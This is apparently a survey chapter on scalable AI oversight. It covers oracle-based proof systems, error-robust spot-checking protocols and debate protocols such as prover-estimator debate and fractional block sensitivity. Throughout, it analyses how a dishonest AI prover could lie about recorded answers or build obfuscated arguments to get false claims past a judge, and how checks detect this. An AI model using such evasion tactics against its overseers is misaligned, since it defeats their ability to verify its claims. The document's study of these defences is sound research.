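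The judge still has to check that these answers come from the oracle, and does so by picking a random point, say z = 10. Alice reveals G(10) = 32 and F(10) = 14, with proofs that they match her commitments. The judge asks the oracle for O(32), which is also 14, and accepts. If Alice had changed the second answer from 64 to 65, her F would be a different polynomial from O(G(z)). Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so she would pass with probability at most 2/101.

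If M asks S questions and the oracle has degree d, a false list of answers passes with probability at most Sd divided by the size of the field. With a million questions, degree 1,000 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, that is about 3 in 10³⁰. Alice may need up to Sd oracle queries to construct F. The guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power and assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard. Chiesa and Liu proved that even random low-degree oracles have no useful PCPs for claims about hidden solutions. The two results are compatible because a PCP must withstand provers with unlimited computing power.

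The single query is not one of M's own questions. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that anyone may query the oracle at any point of the field, such as 32 in the example. If the numbers stood for clauses, G(10) would almost certainly not correspond to any clause.

For yes-or-no judgements, the oracle also needs several variables. Chen and colleagues use a polynomial in one variable, but a nonconstant polynomial of degree d takes the values 0 and 1 at most d times each. Unless all the answers are the same, it can therefore encode at most 2d of them. If each feature has its own variable, as in the warranty example, the same check works with one question polynomial per variable.

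In this version, low degree is easy to achieve, because the formula from Feigenbaum and Fortnow turns any judgement of n yes-or-no features into a polynomial of degree at most n. The difficulty is evaluating that polynomial on inputs that are not ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues suggest the web as a possible oracle, and software can compute the polynomial for a database because it can read every entry. A designer could do the same with a fixed list of 250 legal questions by collecting all the answers and encoding them with eight variables. The theorem would then let a judge check any computation that used this list, but every mistake in the collected answers would remain.

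### Partial structure in human judgement

Paraphrases are the closest thing to extra questions whose answers have a known relation to the original answer, since rewording a question should leave its answer unchanged. Suppose a question has 100 equivalent wordings and 20 of them mislead lawyers. A debater who picks the wording can mislead them every time. If the judge picks wordings at random, lawyers are wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the majority answer over five wordings is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. As with a panel of lawyers, taking the majority increases the error rate if most of the wordings mislead them. Every paraphrase is about the same clause, so this method corrects mistakes caused by wording but not mistakes about substance. Somebody must also check that the wordings mean the same thing.

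Comparisons offer more structure. Suppose lawyers compare clauses in pairs and wrongly judge clause B fairer than clause A. The judge can compare each with randomly chosen clauses and count how many it beats. Clauses that rank between the two will lose to A and beat B, so the count favours A without a direct comparison. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at least one comparison is wrong, and the judge can tell this without knowing the correct ranking.

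But one of the two clauses in every question is still fixed. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 clauses include A, so lawyers who misjudge 1 per cent of all pairs can be wrong about every pair that involves any of five chosen clauses. People may also have no consistent ranking to recover, for example if A is better on price, B on liability and C on notice. And checking for cycles would not reveal that lawyers always prefer the longer clause, just as the tests do not catch the program that multiplies by 8.

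Judgements might also follow a simple formula over ordinary features. Suppose lawyers score outcomes out of ten, and each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. They give 9 for a warranty with punctual delivery, 8 for punctual delivery alone and 2 for late delivery without a warranty. The score for late delivery with a warranty must then be 9 + 2 − 8 = 3. A lawyer can judge all four cases. *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (2024) shows that local correction can work using only points like these, where each feature is either present or absent, even for polynomials with real-number values. To reduce errors, *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) uses small random families of variants that include the disputed point. It repeats the correction on three of these families and takes the most common result.

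Interactions between features make judgement hard to encode. A lawyer might reasonably give late delivery with a warranty an 8, because the warranty pays for the delay. The method can allow for interactions among up to d features, but two such formulas may differ on only a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the points, so it can tolerate errors on less than half that fraction. The limit is 12.5 per cent when only pairs of features can interact and 0.4 per cent when up to seven can. Contracts often depend on combinations of many terms, and the assumption that lawyers' judgements involve only a few interacting terms at a time is untested.

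A simple formula is also easy to learn. A formula with 20 features and only pairwise interactions has 211 coefficients, so software could estimate them from several hundred answers and then replace the lawyer. Chiesa and Liu note that if a verifier could learn an oracle from a few questions, ordinary PCP techniques might apply, because a program could simulate each oracle call. A neural network trained to predict human judgements is such a program. Its code and weights are available, so a prover can encode its calculations as polynomials, though one answer may take a trillion operations. The proof would establish only what the network concludes, and people might still disagree with it. Chen and colleagues list proofs for a broader class of learnable oracles as an open problem.

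Formalisation removes the need for human answers wherever a question has an exact definition. Software can check whether two payment dates conflict or whether a contract defines every term it uses, and codes and PCPs apply fully to these steps. Suppose this settles 900 of the 1,024 clauses and leaves 124 for lawyers. If each sound clause has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one falls from above 99.99 per cent to 71 per cent, which is still far too high when a single false alarm can defeat the argument. People must also judge whether each formal rule captures what the clause means. Specialists can spend more time on that question because one rule may serve thousands of contracts, but if they get a rule wrong, the software will repeat the mistake in every contract that uses it.

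## Spot-checking computations that survive some wrong answers

People can only answer ordinary questions, so a designer who wants redundancy in human judgement has to build it into M, the procedure that combines the answers. Suppose M reaches the same conclusion even when hundreds of answers are wrong. To get a false conclusion accepted, Alice has to lie about hundreds of answers, and a judge who checks a few dozen at random will probably find a lie. Chen and colleagues built several protocols on this idea. The protocols need only one AI system, so Alice has no opponent.

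### What counts as a wrong answer

Suppose M asks lawyers 10,000 questions about a contract and returns the majority answer, and the lawyers say "yes" to 5,501 of them. Changing any 500 answers leaves at least 5,001 "yes" answers, so M still returns "yes". M is therefore *ε-robust* with ε = 5 per cent, meaning that changing up to 5 per cent of the oracle's answers (here, the lawyers') cannot change M's output.

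Counting changes is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose M first asks whether English or French law governs the contract, and then asks 9,999 questions about that country's law. If people get only the first answer wrong, the other questions all change, and the record differs from the true one in all 10,000 positions.

Chen and colleagues therefore count changes level by level, where the questions in a level depend only on answers from earlier levels.

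1. Take the oracle's answers to the first level and change some of them.
2. Work out which questions M would ask next, given the changed answers, and get the oracle's real answers to those questions.
3. Change some of these answers, and continue in the same way to the last level.

A record is ε-close to the true one if this procedure can produce it by changing at most an ε fraction of the positions in total. M is ε-robust if it gives the same output for every ε-close record. The mistake about the governing law now counts as one change, so a robust M has to reach the right conclusion even after taking the wrong branch. If the contract is fair under French law but unfair under English law, M is not robust for any useful ε.

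Guan and colleagues later simplified the definition. They take any list of answers, run M on it, and count the answers that differ from those the oracle would give to the questions M asks. They also require robustness only for the input under review, whereas Chen and colleagues require it for every input. On another contract, the lawyers' answers might split 5,100 to 4,900, and M would then tolerate only 99 changes.

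The judge doesn't know the true split, but can require Alice to prove that her record contains at least 5,501 "yes" answers. If the true majority is "no", at least 501 of these entries must be false. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. If Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers support a statement when most do not, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If she claims only 50 out of 99, a single false entry could decide the result, and Bob may object that her claim is too sensitive. They note that ε-robustness is a special case of a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a measure covered in the next section.

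### The hash-tree protocol

The simplest protocol uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string of, say, 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. Alice hashes each of her 10,000 question-answer pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string, the root, is left. To reveal one entry later, she sends it with 14 of the other hashes, and the judge's software recomputes the root. She can't change an entry after sending the root without finding two texts with the same hash.

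1. Alice runs M, records every question and answer, and sends the root.
2. She proves that she knows a record that matches the root, and that M asks exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers.
3. The judge picks 2/ε random positions, and Alice opens them.
4. People answer the opened questions. The judge accepts if every opening is valid and every answer agrees with Alice's record.

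Step 2 uses a protocol that Kilian published in 1992, which needs very little communication even when M is large. It covers all the ordinary steps of M, so Alice can't replace hard questions with easy ones, but it doesn't show that the answers are right. Alice has to prove that she *knows* a suitable record because one almost certainly exists whether or not she knows it. There are vastly more possible records than 256-bit strings, so many records match any given root.

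Suppose the conclusion is false. Because M is robust, more than an ε fraction of Alice's recorded answers must differ from the oracle's. One random check misses these entries with probability at most 1 − ε, so q independent checks all miss them with probability at most

(1 − ε)^q ≤ e^(−εq).

For q = 2/ε, the miss probability is at most 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues state their theorem with a more cautious error of 1/2, which leaves room for the small chance that the cryptography fails. In the example, ε = 0.05 gives 40 checks. To reduce the miss probability to one in a million, the judge needs e^(−0.05q) ≤ 10⁻⁶, which gives q = 277.

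The number of checks depends on ε, not on the number of questions, so 277 would also be enough for ten million judgements. But if M tolerates only one wrong answer in 10,000, then 2/ε is 20,000, and checking everything would be less work. The contract argument with a panel for each clause tolerates at most about 0.05 per cent wrong answers, so the formula gives about 4,100 checks, four times the number of clauses.

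The judge could also ignore Alice and poll people on randomly chosen questions. If 5,501 of the 10,000 answers are "yes", a poll needs about 2,000 answers to reduce the chance of naming the wrong majority to one in a million. The number of answers needed grows as 1/ε² for a poll but only as 1/ε for checking Alice's record, so her help matters most when the margin is small. It also matters when M does something more complicated than count votes.

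### Proofs of proximity and checksums

A prover that can find hash collisions could defeat the hash-tree protocol. Guan and colleagues doubt that scalable oversight should rest on unproved cryptographic assumptions while AI is making rapid progress on such problems. They cite AI-written preprints from October 2026 that argue against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain problems are, and another preprint that attacks elliptic-curve cryptography, assuming those arguments are correct. None of these preprints is about hash collisions, but the security of hash functions is also unproved.

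Chen and colleagues give two protocols that remain secure against provers with unlimited computing power. Both use an *interactive proof of proximity*, which replaces the written proof in a PCP of proximity with a conversation between Alice and the judge. The judge still reads only a few entries of a long record, and Alice will almost certainly fail if that record is far from every record with the claimed property.

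Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead*, showed how a judge can read less of the record by communicating more with Alice. For computations that need only a few successive steps when run in parallel, the number of entries read times the length of the conversation is about the length of the record, up to logarithmic factors. For a record of 10,000 entries, the judge might read on the order of 100 and exchange a similar number of symbols with Alice. Goyal, Hong and Kalai found an error in the original proof, which Rothblum and Rothblum corrected in June 2026 with a small change to the protocol.

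The simpler of the two protocols is for questions that do not depend on earlier answers. Here the long record is the true record of M's questions and people's actual answers. Nobody has written it all down, but Alice can't change it, because M determines the questions and people determine the answers.

1. Alice and the judge hold the conversation for a proof that M accepts the true record. In the known constructions, the judge can leave all the reading until the end.
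2. The judge names the positions to read, and Alice supplies the question and answer at each one.
3. People answer these questions to check her entries. Alice also gives an ordinary interactive proof that M really asks these questions at these positions.

If every check passes, the judge has almost certainly read entries from the true record. When the conclusion is false, robustness guarantees that this record is more than ε away from any record that M accepts, so the judge will probably reject.

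If later questions depend on earlier answers, Alice can't use an ordinary interactive proof to show which questions M asks, because those questions then depend on human judgement. The more general protocol therefore uses a proof of proximity for each level, working back from the last level to the first. But a proof about the first level shows only that the second-level questions follow from *some* record close to the true one. There may be many such records, and Alice could switch between them depending on which entries the judge asks to see.

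To prevent this, Alice first sends a *checksum* of each level. Its two parts are the sum of the answers and the sum of each answer times its position, both modulo 11. For the five answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the checksum is (3, 8). Changing the second answer to 1 gives (4, 10), and changing the fifth to 1 gives (4, 2). Records that differ from the original in at most one place all have different checksums, so the checksum identifies which of these records Alice is using.

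Chen and colleagues use Reed-Solomon codes to extend this to more changes. A checksum of 2ρ symbols distinguishes all records within ρ changes of the true one. If two different records in this group had the same checksum, their difference would be a nonzero codeword with at most 2ρ nonzero symbols, but every nonzero codeword in this code has at least 2ρ + 1. Alice can still lie about a few answers, but she must tell the same lies throughout the conversation.

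The checksum stops her from changing her story but does not correct human mistakes. If each symbol can hold a whole question and its answer, the checksum is 2ε times as long as the record, or 10 per cent of its length when ε is 5 per cent.

The judge in this protocol needs many more human answers as the number of levels grows, because each level gets only an equal share of ε and the proofs about the earliest levels have to detect the smallest deviations. With ten levels, the judge needs about 29 times as many answers as with one, before counting the extra repetitions that keep the overall error low.

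### Resetting the prover

Guan and colleagues get a similar guarantee without hash functions, by resetting Alice. She computes an encoding of her record and of every step of M, but doesn't send it. Whenever the judge wants to read a symbol, the system resets Alice to the moment just after she fixed the encoding and asks for only that symbol. This has the same effect as having her write the encoding down. The judge reads enough symbols to confirm that M accepts, then recovers a few random questions and their answers with Alice's help and puts the questions to people. For ε = 5 per cent, 36 questions are enough for a miss probability of 1/6. Including failures in the other steps, the total error is at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol reduces it.

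The table lists the resources that Chen and colleagues report for their protocols, alongside those for the reset protocol. n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of human judgements, D the depth of the computation, d the number of levels and S the size of M. Õ omits logarithmic factors and, in the last three rows, some other minor ones. The first two rows are for an error of at most 2^(−σ), and the hash-tree and reset rows are for a constant error.

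| Protocol | Secure against | Judge's time | Human answers | Rounds | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity | any prover | Õ(σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | O(σ/ε) | Õ(D) | no |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums | any prover | Õ(σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(σd/ε) | Õ(dD) | yes |
| Hash tree | provers with limited computing power | Õ(1/ε + n) | O(1/ε) | O(1) | yes |
| Resets | any prover the judge can reset | Õ(1/ε + n), after reading M once | O(1/ε) | O(log(n + S)) | yes |
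| Low-degree oracle, no robustness needed | provers with limited computing power | Õ(n) | 1 | Õ(1) | yes |

In the first two rows, the judge's time includes εℓD, so a more robust M can make the conversation longer. A designer can avoid this by running the protocol with an ε smaller than M's actual value. With ℓ = 10,000 questions and ε = 1 per cent, εℓ and 1/ε are both 100.

The image-classifier test by Guan and colleagues shows how much work the method takes in practice. M decided whether a handwritten digit was, say, a 5 by majority vote over many random six-pixel views. In the median case, M could tolerate changes to between 30 and 32 per cent of the answers. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of checks stayed between 74 and 80, with an error below one in a trillion. On the larger tests, Alice's work took about 60 times as long as running M directly,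 although M only had to look up stored answers.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but only on an easy case. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which M was already fairly robust on 256 views. They also point out that the judge could have found the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. That is because the margins were wide, so 1/ε² was not much larger than 1/ε.

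### When people's own answers are wrong

Like the debate theorems, these theorems treat whatever the oracle answers as the truth. If lawyers misjudge a clause and Alice records their mistaken answer, her entry passes the check. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues work out how such mistakes affect the number of checks, so the calculations below extend their reasoning.

Suppose M uses a fixed list of 10,000 questions, and the correct answer to 5,501 of them is "no". Lawyers wrongly say "yes" to 300 of these, which leaves 5,201 "no" answers. Alice now needs only 202 false entries to make "yes" the majority answer. The judge compares her entries with the lawyers' answers, so only these 202 can fail a check. The 277 checks miss all of them about 0.4 per cent of the time, instead of once in a million.

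In general, if people are wrong on a fraction h of M's questions and Alice's record differs from their answers on a fraction a, her record differs from the correct answers on at most h + a. The conclusion is safe if h + a ≤ ε. Human mistakes and Alice's lies therefore share one error budget, and the judge has to detect any rate of lying above ε − h. For a miss probability η, this takes

q ≥ ln(1/η) / (ε − h)

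checks. With ε at 5 per cent and η at one in a million, the costs are:

| Human mistakes | Left for Alice's lies | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 277 |
| 1% | 4% | 346 |
| 2% | 3% | 461 |
| 3% | 2% | 691 |
| 4% | 1% | 1,382 |

If people are wrong on exactly 5 per cent of the questions, a single lie could change the conclusion, so the judge would have to check everything. Above 5 per cent, even checking everything may not help.

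The budget is shared because the designer has built M to tolerate a 5 per cent change to the *correct* answers, whereas Chen and colleagues assume that M tolerates changes to the oracle's *actual* answers. If M tolerated a 5 per cent change to the lawyers' answers, 277 checks would still be enough, and the correct answers would lead to the same conclusion because they are only 3 per cent away. But a designer who knows only that M tolerates a 5 per cent change to the correct answers can count on it tolerating just a further 2 per cent change to the lawyers' answers, which are already 3 per cent off.

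Adaptive questions make the budget harder to control, because h has to cover the questions in Alice's record, and her lies can affect which questions appear there. If she lies once about the governing law, M may then ask about a legal system that the lawyers barely know, and they may be wrong on far more than 3 per cent of these questions. Alice can record their mistaken answers faithfully, and 691 random checks have only about a 7 per cent chance of including her one lie. The designer therefore has to limit human error on every branch that a few lies could lead to.

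Inconsistent answers can lead the judge to reject an honest Alice. The theorems assume that the oracle always answers a question in the same way. Suppose instead that lawyers give an unusual answer 1 per cent of the time, at random. Since one mismatch is enough for rejection, an honest record is rejected about 33 per cent of the time with 40 checks and about 94 per cent of the time with 277. The judge can fix this by asking five more lawyers whenever an answer disagrees with Alice's record, and following their majority. With 277 checks, this takes about 14 extra answers on average and reduces the chance of rejecting an honest record to below 1 in 10,000. A dishonest Alice gains almost nothing, because the five lawyers will usually confirm that her entry is false. Questions that divide lawyers almost evenly would need much larger panels.

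An honest Alice may also have to predict people's answers, because collecting all 10,000 would defeat the purpose of the protocol. If 1 per cent of her predictions are wrong, a second panel will confirm the mismatches, and she will usually fail. The judge therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, for example by making 900 checks and accepting up to 16. An honest Alice would then fail about 1 per cent of the time, and a record with more than 5 per cent false entries would pass less than once in a million. Any human mistakes would count towards the same 5 per cent, so the judge would need more checks to allow for them.

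### Which tasks are robust

The theorems show what a judge can do with a robust computation, but not which real tasks have one. Chen and colleagues list this as a question for experiments. They expect redundancy can make many tasks robust, but leave open how to model this formally.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids the robustness assumption by having the oracle sign each answer cryptographically. Alice can then prove that every answer in her record is genuine, so the judge doesn't have to repeat any questions. However, a lawyer's signature shows only that the lawyer gave the answer, so a signed mistake can still change the result of a fragile computation. Alice also needs a signature for each of the 10,000 answers, so lawyers would have to answer every question. The method saves more work when the oracle is a database or a model that trusted hardware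 can run and sign for.

Chen and colleagues also assume the judge has a description of M and lacks only the time to run it. A law firm may be able to write down how to review a contract, but nobody has a complete procedure for judging a new scientific theory. Li and colleagues contrast this fixed computation with recursive debate, in which the debaters break a claim into sub-claims as they go, and the parties need to agree in advance only on how to combine the answers at each step.

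## Keeping errors from growing in recursive arguments

In a recursive debate, Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, then splits one of those, and continues until she reaches a question a human can answer. The rule that combines the sub-claims at each level determines whether a wrong answer from the human changes the verdict on the original claim.

### Conjunctions and majorities

Suppose the 1,024 clauses of the contract form a tree with five levels, in which a claim is true only if all four sub-claims under it are true. If lawyers independently raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound clauses, the claims one level up are wrong 3.9 per cent of the time. Claims at the next three levels are wrong 15, 47 and 92 per cent of the time, and an error at the root is almost certain. If each claim instead followed the majority of three sub-claims, the error rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.03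 per cent after one level and to less than one in a million after two.

An adversary who chooses which leaves are wrong needs only one wrong leaf in the first tree. To overturn a claim in a majority-of-three tree, the adversary has to overturn two of its three sub-claims, so a tree with five levels takes 2⁵ = 32 wrong leaves out of 243. That is 13 per cent of the leaves, compared with 67 per cent in a tree with one level. Extra levels of majority voting suppress random errors, but they also reduce the share of leaves an adversary needs to overturn the argument.

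### Flaws that neither debater can find

Conjunctions cause trouble even when all the human answers are correct, because Bob has to know which sub-claim to attack. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

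A simplified form of their example from formal logic shows how to construct such an argument. To defend any claim G, Alice picks a statement B that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell. She then makes two claims:

1. If B is true, then G is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then G is true.

If G is true, both claims are true. If G is false, the first claim is false when B is true, and the second is false when B is false. Bob knows this, but he cannot say which claim to attack without working out whether B is true. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, with a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves. If G is false, exactly one leaf is false, and Bob has no reason to suspect one more than another. A judge who checks 20 of them has about a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one.

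Barnes and Christiano also give an example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite, although nobody has published its factors. Alice claims it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob can prove it has factors, but to say which claim is false, he would need to know something about where they lie. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work in practice, since Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime.

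In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were long and conjunctive too. Two of them already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater. Almost every step the judge checks in an obfuscated argument is correct, as every step is in an honest one. They concluded that a large argument can be trusted only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small enough or because "it is correct unless it has many flaws".

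*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a different remedy. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some interval. If she denies that there is a factor where he planted one, he can prove her wrong, which suggests that she doesn't know the answers in the original argument either. But she may answer "I don't know", or notice that the number differs from those in real debates. Bob also can't always produce a solved example, because for some puzzles based on hash functions it is hard to find even one puzzle together with its solution. The protocols below instead limit how sensitive an argument may be to its sub-claims.

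### The Lipschitz condition

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step, including each predicted human answer. This loses the main benefit of recursion, since the full argument may be far too long to write. The protocol also needs a limit on sensitivity, because people's answers vary and Alice has to predict probabilities.

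Suppose lawyers always accept each of the 1,024 clauses, and Alice predicts that they accept each one 99.9 per cent of the time. No single prediction looks wrong, yet together they imply that the contract passes only 36 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be *K-Lipschitz*. For every input and every alternative oracle H′,

|Pr[M(H) = 1] − Pr[M(H′) = 1]| < K · max_z |Pr[H(z) = 1] − Pr[H′(z) = 1]|.

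K limits how much M can magnify small errors in the predicted probabilities. K is about 1,024 for the contract and at most proportional to T for any computation of T steps. When Bob disputes a prediction, the judge must estimate the true probability to within a margin proportional to 1/K, which takes a number of human answers proportional to K². The method therefore saves human effort only if K is well below √T. The constants in the published protocol are also large, so even when K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question.

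The condition covers small shifts in many probabilities. If people are completely wrong about even one clause, the largest difference between H and the truth is 1, and for any K of 1 or more the inequality gives no useful bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what debate can do when the oracle is wrong on some subset of questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to recursion and makes Bob's task easier by no longer requiring him to find the false sub-claim.

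1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that sub-claim. At the last level, human judgement determines whether Alice was right about Bob's error.

At every level, the protocol also compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its sub-claims imply, and rewards Alice if she predicted the direction of any inconsistency. The stakes rise with each level so that an honest Alice who catches Bob recovers all her earlier losses.

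Suppose one of Alice's 100 sub-claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99 per cent probability of being true. Alice can only guess, so the sub-claim she picks is probably true. Bob's estimate is then off by one percentage point, and she earns almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average gain across questions small without using much more computation than she does. Their bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per level, so that number has to stay small.

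A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, but his account implies that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice can't point to a large error in any single estimate, so she needs an argument whose conclusion depends less on small changes in these probabilities.

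The June 2025 condition, *(ε, ρ)-stability*, requires that changing Bob's probabilities by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, where ρ < 1. An honest Alice needs this condition to win, but Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice without it. An unstable argument therefore makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't reward dishonesty.

That definition limits the error in Bob's *conditional* probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to the earlier ones. It does not cover the dishonest Bob above. If the first 99 sub-claims are true, he has to call the last one certainly false, which is an error of 100 points. A revised definition uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning each sub-claim's overall chance of being true, and Bob's are only one point off. Under this definition, ρ can't be below 1 if the conclusion depends on the sub-claims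 at all, so ρ limits how fast errors may grow from one level to the next.

Independent evidence is one source of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a stable argument exists if each human judgement has enough supporting questions whose answers are nearly always right, whatever the answers to the others. They warn that asking people the questions is not enough to establish this independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes replied that the condition excludes any proof that needs all its steps, and that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020.

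An early attempt to train models with this protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model in both roles on reading-comprehension questions, with stronger models judging the leaves. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Because the model was so small, the result is weak evidence about capable debaters, but it shows that a good equilibrium helps little if training does not reach it.

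### Fractional block sensitivity

In 2026, Li and colleagues built a simpler protocol on a measure from the theory of query complexity. Let f be the rule that combines the sub-claims, and let z be the list of answers that Alice gives for them. A set B of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of her answers in B would reverse the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the solution of a linear program:

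maximise Σ_B w_B, with w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B, and Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

The program assigns weights to the sensitive blocks and makes their total as large as possible, while the weights of the blocks containing any one sub-claim can add up to at most 1. The total is large if there are many small blocks that barely overlap.

This is another form of the revised stability condition. Suppose Alice is honest and Bob claims that, for each block B, exactly the answers in B are wrong with probability εw_B. Bob then doubts each sub-claim by at most ε but doubts the conclusion by ε times the total weight. The optimal total weight is therefore ρ, the largest factor by which small doubts can grow.

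Every linear program has a *dual* with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the sub-claims:

minimise Σᵢ tᵢ, with tᵢ ≥ 0 for every sub-claim i, and Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Take the example of Li and colleagues in which Alice falsely says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim that needs a majority. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be false entries in her list. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, and finds a false entry with probability at least

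(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

So ρ = 4. With exactly 99 papers, Alice lists 66, and 17 of those must be false to bring the count down to 49. In the dual, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so it weighs at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. No smaller total is possible, because the first program reaches the same value when a weight of 66/17 is spread evenly over all sets of 17 papers from the 66. Each paper belongs to a fraction 17/66 of those sets, so it carries a weight of exactly 1.

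If Alice lists only 50 of the 99 papers, one false entry changes the result, and ρ is 50. If she says all n sub-claims of a conjunction are true, ρ is n. But ρ depends on her answers as well as on the rule. If she says the conjunction fails because clause 17 is unacceptable, ρ is 1, since Bob only has to check that clause.

### Sampling the sub-claims

Before the debate, the parties agree on the combining rule, the number of levels d and a limit ρ on sensitivity.

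1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She breaks it into sub-claims and answers each one. If these answers do not lead to her previous answer under the agreed rule, she loses at once.
3. Bob solves the dual program. If the sensitivity is above the limit, he shows this and Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that sub-claim.
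5. After d levels, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Suppose Alice's main answer is false. Her false answers on the first level form a sensitive block, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. This block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning then applies to the sub-claim he picked. The probability that Alice loses is therefore at least

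(1/ρ) · (1/ρ) · … · (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and five levels, one run of the debate has a 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false answer. To catch it with 99 per cent probability, the parties must run the debate about 4,700 times. In general, with d levels, reducing the probability of a miss to η takes about ρ^d · ln(1/η) runs. With 99 sub-claims per level, an exhaustive search of the five levels would have to follow 99⁵ paths, or about 9.5 billion.

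Alice gains nothing by hiding which sub-claim is false, because Bob never needs to know. If she hides one false sub-claim in a conjunction of many, he rejects the argument as too sensitive. An honest Alice wins every run if she has an argument within the limit and knows the answers to its sub-claims. Li and colleagues proved that these guarantees hold for each individual question, whereas the guarantees against a dishonest Alice in prover-estimator debate hold only on average.

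Most of the improvement comes from the structure of the argument. If each claim rests on 99 sub-claims and Alice lists 66 as true, a false main claim requires at least 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, false leaves. Picking sub-claims uniformly at random would reach a false leaf about once in 6,700 runs, and Bob's weights raise this to about once in 880.

The number of levels matters more than the number of leaves. A tree with two levels and about 97,500 sub-claims under each claim would also have 9.5 billion leaves, but with ρ = 4 each run would catch a false answer with probability 1/16. However, Alice would have to write down and answer 97,500 sub-claims at each level.

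Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Suppose each step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ when all answers are correct, and all the leaf questions are different. Treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree and reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − η. This checker must consult H at least

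(1 − 2η) · ρ^d

times. For ρ^d = 1,024 and η = 1 per cent, that is 1,004 consultations. To prove this, they show that however the checker divides its questions among the leaves, some sensitive block of leaves receives at most a fraction ρ^(−d) of them. Reversing the human answers in that block would change the correct verdict, but a checker that asks m questions would notice with probability at most m · ρ^(−d).

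The bound counts both the judge's questions and Bob's predictions of human answers. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge can need only one human answer, but the debaters then have to work through the whole tree. The bound applies only if answers to some questions reveal nothing about the others. A protocol that used regularities in human judgement might beat the bound, and Li and colleagues leave this possibility open.

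### Sensitivity and distance

1/ρ resembles the distance of an error-correcting code. When Bob divides his attention as well as possible, 1/ρ is the smallest share of it that any set of false answers that changes the conclusion can receive. If every sensitive block contains at least a fraction δ of the sub-claims, then ρ is at most 1/δ. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, the smallest block contains 17 per cent of the papers, and Bob gives it 26 per cent of his attention.

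But distance counts every position equally, while Bob may put all his weight on one sub-claim. Suppose a conclusion depends only on the first of 99 sub-claims. Then ρ is 1, the best possible value, because Bob knows where to look. Yet one wrong human answer about that sub-claim reverses the conclusion. A low ρ makes a false argument easy to expose, but it does not guarantee redundancy against human error.

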